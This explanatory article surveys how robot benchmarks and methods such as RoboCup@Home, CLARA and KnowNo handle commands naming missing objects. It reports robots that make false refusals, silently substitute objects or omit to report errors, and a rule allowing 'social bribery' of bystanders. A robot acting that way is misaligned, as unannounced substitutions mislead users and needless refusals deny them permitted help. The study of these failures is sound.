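# Impossible and underspecified commands in robot benchmarks: what a robot should do when the requested object or place does not exist

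## What makes a robot command impossible or underspecified

A robot benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare robots or the software that controls them. A typical task pairs a command in ordinary language with a real or simulated scene where the robot has to carry it out. Some benchmarks also include commands that the robot cannot fulfil as given, because the object is not there, the place does not exist, or the wording leaves open what the speaker wants. For example, someone might say "bring me the red mug on the kitchen table" in a kitchen that has no red mug. *Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) uses this command to introduce the problem. The researchers think a household robot should recognise that the request is impossible, explain why, and suggest something else.

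### One command in four kitchens

Suppose a robot is told to fetch a red mug, but the house has none. A referent is the thing in the world that a word or phrase picks out. This command has a missing referent, meaning that it names an object or place that the scene does not contain. It is an impossible command, meaning that no sequence of actions available to the robot can fulfil it in the present scene. It also has a false premise, namely that there is a red mug to fetch. Researchers differ on how broadly they use the term "false premise". Hsieh and colleagues apply it to any command that refers to objects, attributes or relations absent from the surroundings. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for requests whose goal already holds, such as turning off a monitor that is already off.

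If the red mug is in the lounge, a command to fetch it from the kitchen table is still impossible when read strictly. The command is easy to carry out if the robot assumes that the speaker wants the mug and has misremembered where it is. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate through buildings, uses the strict reading. It counts an object in the wrong room as absent from the room in the instruction, so the correct answer is "not found". A helpful person would probably try the lounge too, but a benchmark that required this would need a rule for how far the robot should look before giving up. The strict reading at least limits the search to one room.

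With two red mugs on the table, the command is underspecified because the robot could fulfil it in several ways and can't tell from the wording which mug the speaker wants. Yeke and colleagues call this an ambiguous referent, as when someone asks for "the wooden block" on a table with several distinguishable blocks. The objects need to be distinguishable because if the two mugs are identical, clean and empty, either will do and stopping to ask is a nuisance, whereas the question is worth asking if one of them holds somebody else's tea.

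Finally, suppose there is exactly one red mug on the table, but it is too heavy for the robot's arm. The robot can ground the command, meaning it can link the words to particular objects and places that it perceives or has on record. The difficulty appears only when it tries to lift the mug. In their eight-category taxonomy, Yeke and colleagues distinguish requests that break the physical constraints of the scene, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, from requests that need an ability the robot lacks. The heavy mug fits better under missing ability, because a stronger arm could lift it.

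In each of these kitchens, the robot may do best to abstain, that is, to report a problem, ask a question or decline instead of carrying out the command. It can also make several kinds of error, and evaluations differ in how they score them. If the robot brings a blue mug without mentioning the change, it has made a substitution, which means acting on a different object or place from the one requested. If its plan includes "pick up the red mug" when there is no red mug, that step is a fabricated action, one that relies on an object, place or robot function that does not exist. If it reports "no red mug" when the mug is behind the kettle, it has made a false refusal, which means abstaining from a command it could have carried out.

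All these commands are benign. Yeke and colleagues treat harmful requests and jailbreak attacks (prompts that manipulate a model into unsafe behaviour) as a separate line of research.

### From words to movement

Where a robot could detect the missing mug depends on how its software turns words into motion. One common design has two layers. The upper layer is a planner, usually a language model, which turns the command into a list of steps or a short program. The lower layer is a set of skills, ready-made routines such as "go to", "grasp" and "hand over" that send signals to the motors. The planner also needs information about the surroundings. A text-only language model gets a written scene description, perhaps "table, kettle, blue mug, sink". A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, can use the camera picture directly.

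Errors can begin in the object detector, before the robot plans anything. Some detectors accept any phrase, such as "red mug", and return image regions with a confidence score for each. The designer sets a threshold score above which a region counts as a match. If the threshold is too low, the detector can match an orange cup to "red mug", and every later step then runs normally on the wrong object. A threshold that is too high can make it miss a real red mug in shadow. Su and colleagues report that their navigation system is sensitive to this setting and warn that a fixed threshold may work poorly in buildings unlike those in the training data.

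The mismatch can be detected at the planning step, since the command contains "red mug" and the scene description does not. A planner can report this or ask about the blue one. But a language model produces likely text, and "go to the table, pick up the red mug, return to the user" is a likely continuation of the command whatever the scene contains. Even a model that detects the mismatch cannot report it if the developer restricts its answers to a fixed menu of steps that has no option for reporting a problem.

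Next the grasping skill looks up the coordinates of "red mug". If the lookup fails, the program can stop with an error, or the software can substitute the closest name it has, and the robot brings the blue mug. An error is better than a silent substitution, but by then the robot has driven to the kitchen, and a user in another room won't know what went wrong if it simply halts. The last chance to detect the missing mug is during the grasp, when the gripper's fingers close on air or the arm registers no weight. If nobody wrote a check for that, the robot goes on to the "hand over" step with an empty gripper. With the mug that is too heavy, the first sign of a problem may not appear until the grasp.

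A vision-language-action model (VLA) merges these layers, taking camera images and a command and producing robot movements directly. In the experiments of Hsieh and colleagues, the model receives the view from a front camera, the command and the arm's five previous joint positions. It then predicts the path of the robot's hand across the image, along with the next action, given as eight numbers: seven joint velocities and an open-or-closed value for the gripper. The model does not look objects up in a list, so a missing mug causes no lookup error, and none of the eight numbers can represent the mug's absence. Unless the designers add a separate check or train the model to produce words as well as motion, the arm will move even when the requested object is missing.

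### Complete and incomplete object lists

How a robot can tell that an object is missing also depends on what its list of objects covers. A simulator can give the planner the name of everything in the room. If "red mug" is not on that list, there is no red mug, and the planner can detect this by comparing words, allowing for synonyms like "cup". This relies on what logicians call the closed-world assumption, that whatever the record omits is false.

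A robot that builds its list of objects from its own cameras cannot conclude that an object doesn't exist because it isn't on the list. The robot sees only part of its surroundings at any moment (partial observability), and its list covers only what it has recognised so far. A mug that isn't listed may be behind the kettle or in the dishwasher. Su and colleagues centre their benchmark on this problem because a single viewpoint cannot confirm that an object is absent. Yeke and colleagues avoid it by pairing each command with one still image and asking only whether the observed scene contains the object.

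Evidence that an object is missing builds up slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that users are right nine times in ten about which room the mug is in, that it is equally likely to be anywhere in that room, and that the robot never overlooks it in a place it has inspected. If the robot searches half the room without finding the mug, the chance that it is there falls only from 90% to 82%. After nine-tenths of the room, the chance is still 47%, and it drops to about 8% only after 99%. A robot will therefore give many false refusals if it treats an unfinished list of objects as complete, but it may never stop searching if it insists on certainty.

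### Why most benchmarks assume that every command is feasible

Su and colleagues observe that the usual navigation datasets, and the systems built on them, are designed as if every instruction were feasible. Hsieh and colleagues similarly criticize robotics benchmarks in general for measuring little besides how well robots carry out correct instructions.

The reasons for leaving impossible commands out of robot benchmarks look mostly practical. A possible command has an end state that software can check, such as the mug being in the user's hand. It often has a best route as well, and navigation benchmarks commonly score a robot by comparing its path with the shortest one to the goal. When the object is absent, there is no shortest path to compare against. Many different searches of a room are reasonable, and nothing in the scene shows when a search is finished. Developers also usually train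 robot policies on recordings of completed tasks, and nobody can record a successful fetch of a mug that is not there. Su and colleagues point out that standard navigation systems have no "not found" output, so a test with missing objects would have nothing to count as a correct answer.

Verifying that an object is absent also takes work. Su and colleagues rewrote feasible instructions to name a plausible object missing from the room, then ran a detector over every panorama of that room to confirm that the object was absent. After removing cases they could not verify or score reliably, they kept 45% of the episodes in the original dataset.

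### Why include impossible commands

People misremember where things are. Su and colleagues cite a 2002 study of object-location memory by Wang and others, in which participants mislocated an item in roughly one recall trial in seven. The figure is suggestive, but it comes from a laboratory. Three of the study's four researchers, Johnson, Wang and Zhang, described the task the group was using in *An ACT-R Model of Human Object-Location Memory* (2003). It used drawings on a computer screen rather than rooms or real objects. Participants saw eight black-and-white drawings, one at a time, each with two black squares as landmarks. They then saw two copies of a drawing, such as a chair, and had to pick the one in its original position.

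Error rates in such experiments also vary considerably with the task. In *Graded expression of source memory revealed by analysis of gaze direction*, people gave the wrong location for 22.1% of the objects they correctly recognised and could not remember the location of another 11.4%. People know their own kitchens better than a laboratory display, but in a shared kitchen someone else may move a mug without their knowledge. These studies make it plausible that users will send robots for objects that are not there, but they do not measure how often this happens in households.

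A second reason is that a success rate on feasible commands may not show whether a robot checks the command against the scene. If the testers always leave exactly one mug on the table, and it is always red, a robot that ignores the word "red" scores as well as one that checks the colour. Testers can distinguish the two only by changing the scene or the command. Hsieh and colleagues tested a baseline VLA trained only on commands with true premises. In a block-sliding task, it succeeded in 88% of the feasible episodes but flagged none of the false premises. That failure is hardly surprising given its training, but the success rate alone could not have revealed it.

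A robot that refuses every command would get a perfect score on impossible ones. A fair test therefore needs a matched control, a possible version of the same command, to check that the robot can do the task when nothing is missing.

A robot's mistake can do harm immediately, whereas a chatbot's false answer usually has no effect until a person believes it and acts on it. The robot may tip out somebody's coffee while the user is in another room and unable to stop it. Yeke and colleagues add that errors compound in tasks with many steps, as when a robot fills the wrong mug and then carries it to the wrong person. Su and colleagues mention that a robot may also go on searching indefinitely.

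### Are such commands contrived?

Researchers can fairly be accused of inventing some of these commands to make robots fail. Hsieh and colleagues, for example, include a request to open "the top elephant" in a scene with a chest of drawers. A robot that rejects this request has not shown that it would notice a missing mug. The accusation is much weaker for plausible commands. One instruction that Su and colleagues generated asks for a stool in a laundry room that has none, and a person might make the same request after misremembering what is in the room.

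Neither benchmark shows how often this happens with robots in use. Su and colleagues call wrongly located objects common in human instructions, but they support this with the recall study, not a count of commands that people gave to robots. Hsieh and colleagues concede that they set the mix of false premises artificially and that it may not match how often they actually occur.

How often commands are impossible affects which robot is better to have. In VLN-NF, half of the instructions are impossible because Su and colleagues paired each feasible one with an infeasible twin. Suppose the share in a real home were one in a hundred. Over a thousand commands, a robot that caught every impossible command but wrongly refused 5% of the possible ones would turn down ten impossible requests and about fifty that it could have carried out. Most owners would switch the checking off. That is a reason to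 report false refusals separately from correct abstentions. Testing impossible commands is still useful, since a robot that never abstains would have gone after all ten missing objects.

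## Missing drinks and erroneous commands in the RoboCup@Home competition

RoboCup@Home is an annual competition in which domestic robots do chores and look after guests in a mock apartment. Its organisers have put mistakes into some of the commands since at least 2010, well before language models could plan for robots. Many of these commands come up in the unscripted General Purpose Service Robot test (GPSR), in which a computer program generates a command and a person reads it aloud to the robot. According to *Desiderata for Planning Systems in General-Purpose Service Robots* (2019), the organisers wanted this test to make robots clarify goals with the user, plan without knowing every object in the apartment, and handle failures during execution.

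### A drink that is not at the bar

The simplest case of a missing object in the 2018 rules is a drink. *Rules & Regulations* (Matamoros, Rascon and colleagues, 2018) describes the Cocktail Party, an event for the Social Standard Platform League, in which all teams use the same model of robot. At least five guests wait in one room, three of them with drink orders, and a bartender stands at a bar in another room. The robot takes the orders, drives to the bar and tells the bartender each order, along with the guest's name and a description that would let the bartender find that guest.

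The referees have left one of the ordered drinks off the bar. The robot should notice this, tell the bartender which drink is missing, and list three alternatives. Then it has to go back to the party, find the right guest (who may have moved), offer the alternatives, take a new order and return to the bar. If the robot can't work out which drink is missing, it can ask the bartender, who will also suggest three alternatives.

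The whole event is worth 270 points. A robot earns 20 points for noticing the missing drink and another 20 for giving three available alternatives. A robot that has to ask the bartender gets 5 for understanding and repeating the answer. Finding the guest again and correcting the order is worth up to 35 more. Describing the three guests accurately is worth 90, so a team short of time had more reason to work on recognising hair and clothes than on detecting a missing drink.

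This is about as easy a test of detecting absence as a real room allows. All the available drinks stand on one flat surface, so a robot that can see the whole bar only has to compare the drinks with the orders, without searching the apartment. The robot's programmers also know that one ordered drink is missing every time. If the guests order three different drinks, a robot that names one of them at random will be right a third of the time, and the score sheet has no deduction for naming the wrong one. The test also lacks a matched control, which would be a party where the bar has every ordered drink and the robot should report nothing missing.

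### Complete, incomplete and erroneous commands

The second stage of the 2018 competition went further with the Enhanced Endurance General Purpose Service Robot test (EE-GPSR). Each robot receives three commands and has five minutes for each. One command is complete, one leaves out information the robot needs, and one contains an error. The team chooses whether a command involves a sequence of three simple actions, dealing with people, or handling objects. The referees choose which command is incomplete and which contains the error.

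The incomplete commands leave out ordinary details. "Bring me a drink" doesn't specify which drink, and a command to guide Joe somewhere doesn't specify where Joe is or what he looks like. The robot can ask, start searching, or make its own choice. The ordinary GPSR test is stricter, and if the robot picks a random drink in that test, the jury treats the command as one from an easier category.

Matamoros and colleagues give examples of erroneous commands and what might be wrong with each. The robot may have to bring Ana the water from the cupboard when the water is on the dinner table. It may have to serve chocolate flakes when the box is empty but there are plain flakes. Or it may have to find James in the living room and guide him to the car when he is in the bedroom, or when he is lying unconscious on the living room floor. In that last case, James is where the command places him, and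 the false premise is that he can walk.

In most of these examples, the person or object is somewhere else in the apartment, so the robot can't carry out the command as worded but can still do what the operator (the person who gave the command) presumably wants. Under the rules, a robot that notices the error should look for another solution, then return to the operator and explain what went wrong and how it fixed the problem, or why it couldn't. Su and colleagues chose the opposite, strict reading for their navigation benchmark, where an object in the wrong room counts as not found.

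The points follow the same preference. Solving the erroneous command earns 100 points if it concerns people or objects and 70 if it is a string of three actions. Explaining the error earns 20, whether or not the robot carries out the command. So a robot that finds the water on the dinner table, gives it to Ana and never mentions the mistake loses only 20 of the 120 points available. One that correctly reports that the cupboard has no water, and stops there, gets 20. The first robot is plainly better for a thirsty person. But when the solution is a replacement, such as plain flakes for chocolate ones, a robot that doesn't mention the substitution still loses only 20 points.

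The rules are harsher on a robot that can't do the task. Suppose the operator wants a coke and the robot's arm is broken. If the robot says that it can't grasp objects and will skip the command, it scores nothing. It may get a full score if it asks a human assistant to pick up the coke and supervises the delivery, or if it persuades another person in the apartment to bring one (the rules mention social bribery). Teams have good reason to like this scoring because it rewards robots for getting things done, but it gives a robot that correctly reports its inability no more points than one that says nothing.

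The competition does handle mishearing well. Before acting, the robot has to show that it has understood the command by repeating or rephrasing it, and it may ask whether the operator said apple juice or pineapple juice. Without this check, a robot that misheard "apple" as "pineapple" would look for pineapple juice, find none, and report an error that the command never contained. The referees also withhold the points for understanding unless the robot actively tries to carry out the command, so a robot that declines everything can't collect them. A robot that wrongly refuses the complete command gets no points for understanding or solving it, but the score sheet has no further deduction.

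### From explaining the error to working around it

Earlier editions rewarded the explanation much more. In RoboCup@Home's *Rules & Regulations* (2010), the standard example of an erroneous command is a request for the red cup from the kitchen table when no red cup is there. The robot should say that it could not bring the cup because there was no red cup on the table. The score sheet gives 200 points for understanding the command and starting work, 200 for getting as far as the error, 200 for indicating a problem, 200 for returning to the user and explaining it, and 100 for an alternative solution.

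RoboCup@Home's *Rulebook* (2011) kept the red cup and moved the incomplete and erroneous commands into a separate test. It raised the reward for an alternative to 200 points on the score sheet, though the text of the rule still lists 100. The comparison below uses the 2018 rules' values for commands about people or objects and leaves out the 10 points those rules gave for understanding each command.

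| What the robot does | 2010 | 2011 | 2018 (EE-GPSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for missing information (incomplete command) | 200 of 700 | 300 of 800 | 20 of 100 |
| Indicates and explains the problem (erroneous command) | 400 of 900 | 400 of 1,000 | 20 of 120 |
| Offers or carries out another solution (erroneous command) | 100 of 900 | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 120 |

In 2010, a robot that drove to the table, saw no red cup, came back and said so could earn 800 of the 900 points. The same behaviour was worth a sixth of the total in 2018. The 2010 score sheet is better for testing whether a robot detects that a command is impossible, because it records separately whether the robot understood the command, noticed the error and explained it. A zero for the erroneous command in 2018 could mean that the robot misheard, got lost or never noticed the error.

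The older rules were also more specific about substitution. A robot could bring the blue cup if it told the user about the problem, mention the blue cup without bringing it, or search the apartment for the red one. Bringing an object of another class would be wrong. The 2018 rules require only a reasonable alternative, and the referees decide what is reasonable.

In both versions, the programmers can know that an erroneous command is coming. In 2010 the team picked the category of each command, though nobody was allowed to tell the robot which it was. In the 2018 EE-GPSR, once a robot has had a complete command and an incomplete one, the third has to be erroneous, so a team could in principle program the robot to identify it by counting.

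*RoboCup@Home 2026 Rulebook* (Rügemer, 2025) announced the final rules for 2026, and according to RoboCup@Home's release notes, a language model now rephrases the generated GPSR commands. RoboCup@Home's *Forms & Score Sheets* (2026) offer 80 points for understanding each of three spoken commands, with deductions if the team needs to bring in its own speaker or the robot asks for a rephrasing. The 2010 and 2011 rules instead gave the robot points for a reasonable question, but they rewarded questions about information missing from the command, whereas a rephrasing helps a robot that failed to understand the command.

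Memmesheimer, Pavlichenko and colleagues (2026), whose team won the league's Open Platform division in 2024, now use large language models in their robot. The University of Bonn reports that at the 2026 German Open, the team's robot understood all three GPSR commands and presented a plan for them, but had time to carry out only parts of two.

### Assuming that the object exists

Before language models, a team that wanted its robot to handle unseen objects had to build the reasoning by hand. Jiang, Walker and colleagues did this in *Open-World Reasoning for Service Robots* (2019), with the EE-GPSR test in mind. They started from a weakness in classical planning software, which takes a starting state, a goal and a set of action rules, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Such a planner makes the closed-world assumption, so if the robot has no water bottle on record,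 the planner finds no way to deliver one and fails before the robot has looked anywhere.

Jiang and colleagues handle this by adding a bottle to the record. Suppose the user asks for the water bottle from the dining table. The software first reduces the command to a task, an object and a location. If the record contains no such bottle, the software adds one, labels it both "water bottle" and "hypothetical", and records the assumption that it is on the dining table. It also sets the goal of the user having an object labelled "water bottle". The planner can then produce an ordinary plan, such as driving to the table, looking at it, picking up the bottle and bringing it back.

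Jiang and colleagues call the looking step a realizer action. Its defined effect is to confirm that the hypothetical bottle is on the table, but the camera reports only real objects, so this effect never occurs. After each action, the software checks whether the rest of the plan would still reach the goal. This check always fails after a realizer action, so the robot plans again using what it has just seen. If there is a real water bottle on the table, the new plan uses it. If there isn't, and the planner can find no other way to reach the goal, diagnostic rules identify which assumption was false, and the robot reports it to the user.

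The first plan therefore includes picking up a bottle that the robot has never seen. If the robot treated that bottle as real, this step would be a fabricated action. The label prevents this, because the robot has to replace the hypothetical bottle with an observed one before it can grasp anything. I think this is the most useful idea in the system, because it lets the robot act on what the user said without recording it as a fact.

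Jiang and colleagues evaluated the method by demonstrating it on a domestic robot, which either retrieves the object an operator asks for or reports failure. The demonstration shows that the method can work, but not how often it would. Jiang and colleagues also compared their system with five earlier ones, feature by feature. By their assessment, it was the only one that both reported inconsistent information to the user and had run on a robot that could navigate, handle objects and interact with people.

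The researchers asked other RoboCup@Home teams how their robots would handle a command to find an apple in the kitchen and give it to Patricia at the couch. Only three replied, and all three said they relied on responses specified in advance for this and other situations, not on a general planner.

Any water bottle satisfies the goal, so the planner can use one that the robot already knows about in another room. This is often what the user wants. But the published algorithm runs the diagnostic rules only when planning fails, so a robot that succeeds with a different bottle has no step for telling the user that the dining table was empty. Under the 2018 rules, it would earn the points for solving the command but miss the 20 points for explaining the error.

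Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since addressed the wider problem of robots with incomplete knowledge of actions as well as objects in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*.

### Treating interpretation as planning

A command can also go wrong before the robot starts looking for anything. In *Flexible Command Interpretation on an Interactive Domestic Service Robot*, Schiffer, Hoppe and Lakemeyer (2012) were dissatisfied with robots that matched speech against a small grammar, a fixed set of permitted sentences that each trigger a particular function. Such a robot runs the commands it recognises and rejects the rest, so it cannot handle a command with a missing or wrong word.

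*Natural Language Processing in Domestic Service Robotics* (Schiffer, 2013) describes their alternative, which uses a planner to interpret the sentence. Each of the planner's actions interprets a syntactic element of the utterance rather than moving the robot, and a complete plan is a reading of the whole command. Where an element has more than one possible meaning, the system uses decision theory to compare the alternatives by how likely and how valuable their outcomes are. It can also ask the user for clarification to resolve an ambiguity or deal with an error.

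A calculation with invented values shows why decision theory suits this problem. Suppose the right drink is worth 10 to the user, the wrong one is worth -10, and asking a question subtracts 2 but always reveals which drink the user wants. Asking is then worth 8. If the robot is 95% sure of its interpretation, acting at once is worth 9 on average, so it should act. If it is 60% sure, acting is worth only 2, so it should ask. The two options are equally good at 90%. A fixed grammar can't make this choice because it doesn't represent how likely an interpretation is to be right.

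Schiffer and colleagues tested several versions of the system on utterances of varying complexity, including incomplete and erroneous requests. Interpreting a request this way can reveal that it is ambiguous or lacks a destination, but it can't by itself reveal that the red cup has gone from the kitchen table, because nothing in the sentence is wrong. The robot has to look for the cup, and if it doesn't find it, it needs something like the replanning and diagnosis of Jiang and colleagues.

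### What the fixed lists made easier

Both approaches benefit from having a small set of objects and locations that is known in advance. In 2010 and 2011 the organisers gave teams the lists of objects and locations on the first setup day, and assigned every item to a class. Coke, Fanta and Sprite were drinks, for example, and the dinner table and the kitchen table were tables. A robot could therefore detect many underspecified commands by looking up a word. If the operator named a class where the task needed a particular item, the robot could ask which item was meant. It could also use the classes to work out that a blue cup is a tolerable replacement for a red one and a packet of noodles isn't.

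The lists also help a robot determine that an object is missing. A team can tune its object detector for the few dozen items on the list, and the robot has a limited number of known places to search. When the robot reports that there is no red cup on the table, it is relying on a detector tuned to recognize red cups.

This approach limits the robot to what its designers have listed. Jiang and colleagues assume that the knowledge base already contains the concept of whatever the user asks for, even if the robot has never seen an example. They also write a template by hand for each type of task. A request for a "tumbler" may fail if the knowledge base only has "cup". Looking up classes can also lead the robot to ask needless questions, since "the drink" is clear when there is only one in the kitchen.

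The competition rules and the system that Jiang and colleagues built also made no provision for requests that name a missing place, such as the balcony of an apartment without one. The 2010 and 2011 commands took their locations from the official list, so the cup might be missing from the kitchen table, but the table was always there. The system assumes that it knows every location, although Jiang and colleagues say the algorithm could be extended to unknown ones.

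## Deciding whether to act, ask or decline: CLARA and KnowNo

Schiffer and colleagues could weigh acting against asking only because their system estimated how likely each interpretation was. A language model's plan doesn't include such an estimate, and two methods from 2023 are meant to supply one. CLARA collects many plans for the same command and measures how much they differ. KnowNo has the model choose among a few candidate actions and uses commands with known answers to determine how much to trust that choice.

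### How CLARA sorts commands

*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) classifies commands as clear, ambiguous or infeasible, depending on the robot. Its example is "he looks tired, can you help him?", in a place with coffee, a coffee machine, water and bread. The command is clear for a cooking robot, which can make coffee, but infeasible for a cleaning robot, which can't help. It is ambiguous for a massage robot, which could perhaps help but needs to know more.

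The software first estimates how uncertain the model is. It sends the model the command 15 times, each time with a different random selection of worked examples of commands turned into robot actions and a reshuffled list of the objects in the scene. It also tells the model to consider the ambiguity of the goal. The model's answers should vary more across these prompts when the command is vague than when it is clear.

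Suppose the command is "pick a block", the scene has a red, a yellow and a blue block, and three runs produce three different colours. The software removes the fixed part of each action, leaving the keyword, such as "red block". It turns each keyword into a list of numbers called an embedding, in which words with similar meanings lie close together. The uncertainty is the average distance between pairs of answers:

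σ = (1/K) Σₖ [2 / (H(H − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ ‖g(yᵢᵏ) − g(yⱼᵏ)‖

Here H is the number of runs, K the number of keywords in an action, yᵢᵏ the k-th keyword from run i, and g the embedding. In the block example the three distances are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, so σ is about 2.2 (Park and colleagues give 2.1). If all three runs had produced "red block", σ would have been zero.

The researchers set the threshold at the 80th percentile of σ for a sample of clear commands, so about one clear command in five counts as uncertain.

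Only the uncertain commands go on to a second step, where the software prompts a language model with the robot's type and available actions to find out whether the robot can do the task. If the reply contains "yes", the software labels the command ambiguous. Otherwise, it labels the command infeasible. This step can't label a command clear, so a clear command that reaches it leads to a needless question or a false refusal.

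For an ambiguous command, the model completes a sentence beginning "this code is uncertain because" and then writes a question for the user. In the blocks example, it writes that the task gives no criteria for choosing a block and asks the user for some. The software adds the user's answer to the prompt and estimates the uncertainty again.

### What counts as infeasible

Park and colleagues tested CLARA on their SaGC dataset, which covers cooking, cleaning and massage robots in 15 scenes. They wrote 105 clear commands by hand and had GPT-3.5 generate the rest, using a different prompt for each class. Four people who knew what the research was about then accepted, relabelled or discarded each command, changing about 10% of the labels. The main text gives a total of 5,222 commands, but the counts by class (1,749 clear, 1,560 ambiguous and 1,917 infeasible) add up to 5,226.

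In the guidelines for the four checkers, "infeasible" covers both commands irrelevant to the type of robot and commands with a problem about whether an object is present. Yeke and colleagues treat these as two categories, missing capability and missing referent. But SaGC's infeasible commands were generated by prompting GPT-3.5 only for something that the given type of robot could not do. Both infeasible examples printed in the CLARA paper fit that description. In one, a cleaning robot is asked to teach someone to cook. In the other, the robot is a massage robot and someone wants a glass of water, which is present in the scene.

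In another experiment, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on 1,000 of the commands, and it classified 92.6% of the rest correctly. When they trained it on two types of robot and tested it on the third, its average accuracy fell to 33.3%, no better than guessing among three classes. This drop also suggests that the labels depend largely on which words go with which robot. SaGC therefore mainly tests whether a model can match commands to its robot's purpose, and a good score is weak evidence that the model can recognize when a requested object is missing.

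The "ambiguous" class has a problem too. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) object that commands like "cook something delicious" are underspecified rather than ambiguous, and that the robot could settle many of them without asking anyone.

CLARA's best accuracy on SaGC was 71.0%, with InstructGPT, a model long since superseded. The better of two earlier prompting methods reached 53.2% with the same model, and labelling every command infeasible would score about 37%. Park and colleagues don't break the accuracy down by class. If the threshold worked as designed and CLARA classified 80% of the clear commands correctly, it would have been right on roughly two-thirds of the ambiguous and infeasible commands combined.

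The closest results to a breakdown by class come from a test of a robot arm that hands objects to people, which used six clear, six ambiguous and six infeasible commands. With InstructGPT, CLARA classified 16 of the 18 correctly. It asked a question about one clear command, five ambiguous ones and no infeasible ones. The researchers list the infeasible commands as wiping the desk, smashing an object and putting an object on the ground, so these too mostly test what the robot can do.

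### Agreement about an object that is not there

Several of the failures that Park and colleagues publish come from the yes-or-no step, which should catch impossible commands. A user tells a cooking robot to clean the kitchen "after cooking a meal with bacon and banana". Cleaning isn't its job, but the mention of cooking leads the model to judge the command feasible, and CLARA labels it ambiguous. A cleaning robot whose only actions are "clean" and "wipe" gets the command "organize the desk". The model replies that it can, using `robot.organize(desk)`, a function that doesn't exist. The model also wrongly rejects "give a massage in the kitchen" because the command doesn't mention a person.

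In a subtler case, the command is "give someone something to drink" and the people present wear black and white shirts. The model plans to hand a cola to a person in a blue shirt, who appears in one of the prompt's worked examples but not in the scene. CLARA then asks who should get the drink, but not which drink to bring.

In one of two failures from the handover experiment that involve objects missing from the robot's list, the user asks for a Red Bull can that is there but that the vision software has missed. The model plans to hand over the can anyway, with an uncertainty of only 0.54. At the yes-or-no step, the robot then declines because there is no Red Bull on its list. Declining was correct given the list, but it was a false refusal because the can was there.

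In the other, the user wants "a coffee with a sleeve" for a person in a blue shirt, but there is no such coffee. The model generates a plan to deliver a "starbucks can with sleeve", outputs that the robot can do so given more information, and generates a question about which person in a blue shirt the user means. There is only one, and the user says so. The uncertainty drops to zero and the robot picks up the plain Starbucks can. The exchange settles an unnecessary question about the person but does not address the missing coffee.

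These cases show a weakness in CLARA's design, which measures whether the model's answers agree with each other. If a user asks for the red mug, the model may well write "red mug" in all 15 plans whether or not there is one. CLARA then treats the command as clear and never checks whether it is feasible. It would also have skipped this check for the Red Bull command if the threshold had been as high as the 1.24 that Park and colleagues report for the cooking robot.

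Disagreement between answers can also mislead. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tests ways for VLAs to abstain, and finds that the policy's internal signals fail when the varied samples come from perturbing the policy, because the signals then measure the perturbation instead of the policy's uncertainty. CLARA varies the prompt, not a movement policy, but its scores could have the same fault, since some of the disagreement may come from shuffling the examples.

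Park and colleagues acknowledge that CLARA is weak under partial observability, because it treats an object the robot has not yet seen as an ambiguity in the command. In a text-based household simulator, they told the robot to put a saltshaker in a drawer. It searched three countertops, three shelves and a cabinet before finding the saltshaker in a second cabinet. In another run, the command was to put "something" in the drawer, and the user explained that this meant the saltshaker. The robot looked at two countertops and then asked where the saltshaker was. Asking saved some searching, but only because the saltshaker existed.

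### KnowNo: keeping the plausible options

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the model the command, some examples and a written list of the objects in view. The model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The software then shuffles the five choices, prompts the model for the letter of the correct one and records the probability of each letter. It compares letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

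The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one.

To calibrate it, the researchers collect N example commands and label the right option for each. If the model gave the right option a probability f, that example's score is 1 − f, so a higher score means a worse prediction. For an acceptable failure rate ε, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold q̂. An option stays in the set if its probability is at least 1 − q̂.

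In an invented example, there are 19 calibration commands and the failure rate is 15%. Since (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.15) = 17, q̂ is the 17th lowest score. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30. Two mugs are in view on the table, one red and one blue.

| Option | "Bring me the red mug" | "Bring me the mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the red mug | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Bring the blue mug | 0.04 | 0.39 |
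| Bring both mugs | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Put the red mug in the sink | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| What the robot does | Brings the red mug | Asks which of the two |

The 85% follows from a ranking argument. If the new command comes from the same source as the 19 calibration commands, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked together. In 17 of those places, its score is no higher than q̂, so the right option stays in the set. This holds even with a poor model. Ren and colleagues found that KnowNo still met its target with GPT-3.5, which had a marked bias towards the letters D and E, but the robot needed help with 86% of commands, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

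In practice, a team calibrates once and then uses the robot many times, so an unlucky calibration set could leave the robot with a poor threshold. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 examples and a stricter setting, chosen so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

With a target of 85%, a mobile robot in an office kitchen had the right plan 87% of the time and completed 76% of its tasks. Without help, the figures were 62% and 51%. The robot asked for help with 67% of commands, compared with 81% for a simpler method with the same planning success. Both rates are high, but the researchers had deliberately filled the test with ambiguous commands.

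### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee assumes that new commands resemble the calibration commands, that the person gives correct help, that the text lists every relevant object correctly, and that the robot can carry out the actions the model proposes. The drop from 87% to 76% shows what can happen when the robot can't carry out those actions. The accuracy of the text matters more for missing objects, because KnowNo can't correct the list if a detector has added a red mug that isn't there.

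The guarantee is also an average over all commands. If one command in ten named a missing object and the robot mishandled all of them, it could still meet an 85% target by doing well on the rest. Ren and colleagues list seven types of command for their kitchen, including ambiguous and unsafe ones, but none that asks for something that isn't there. Their published results therefore don't measure how KnowNo handles such requests.

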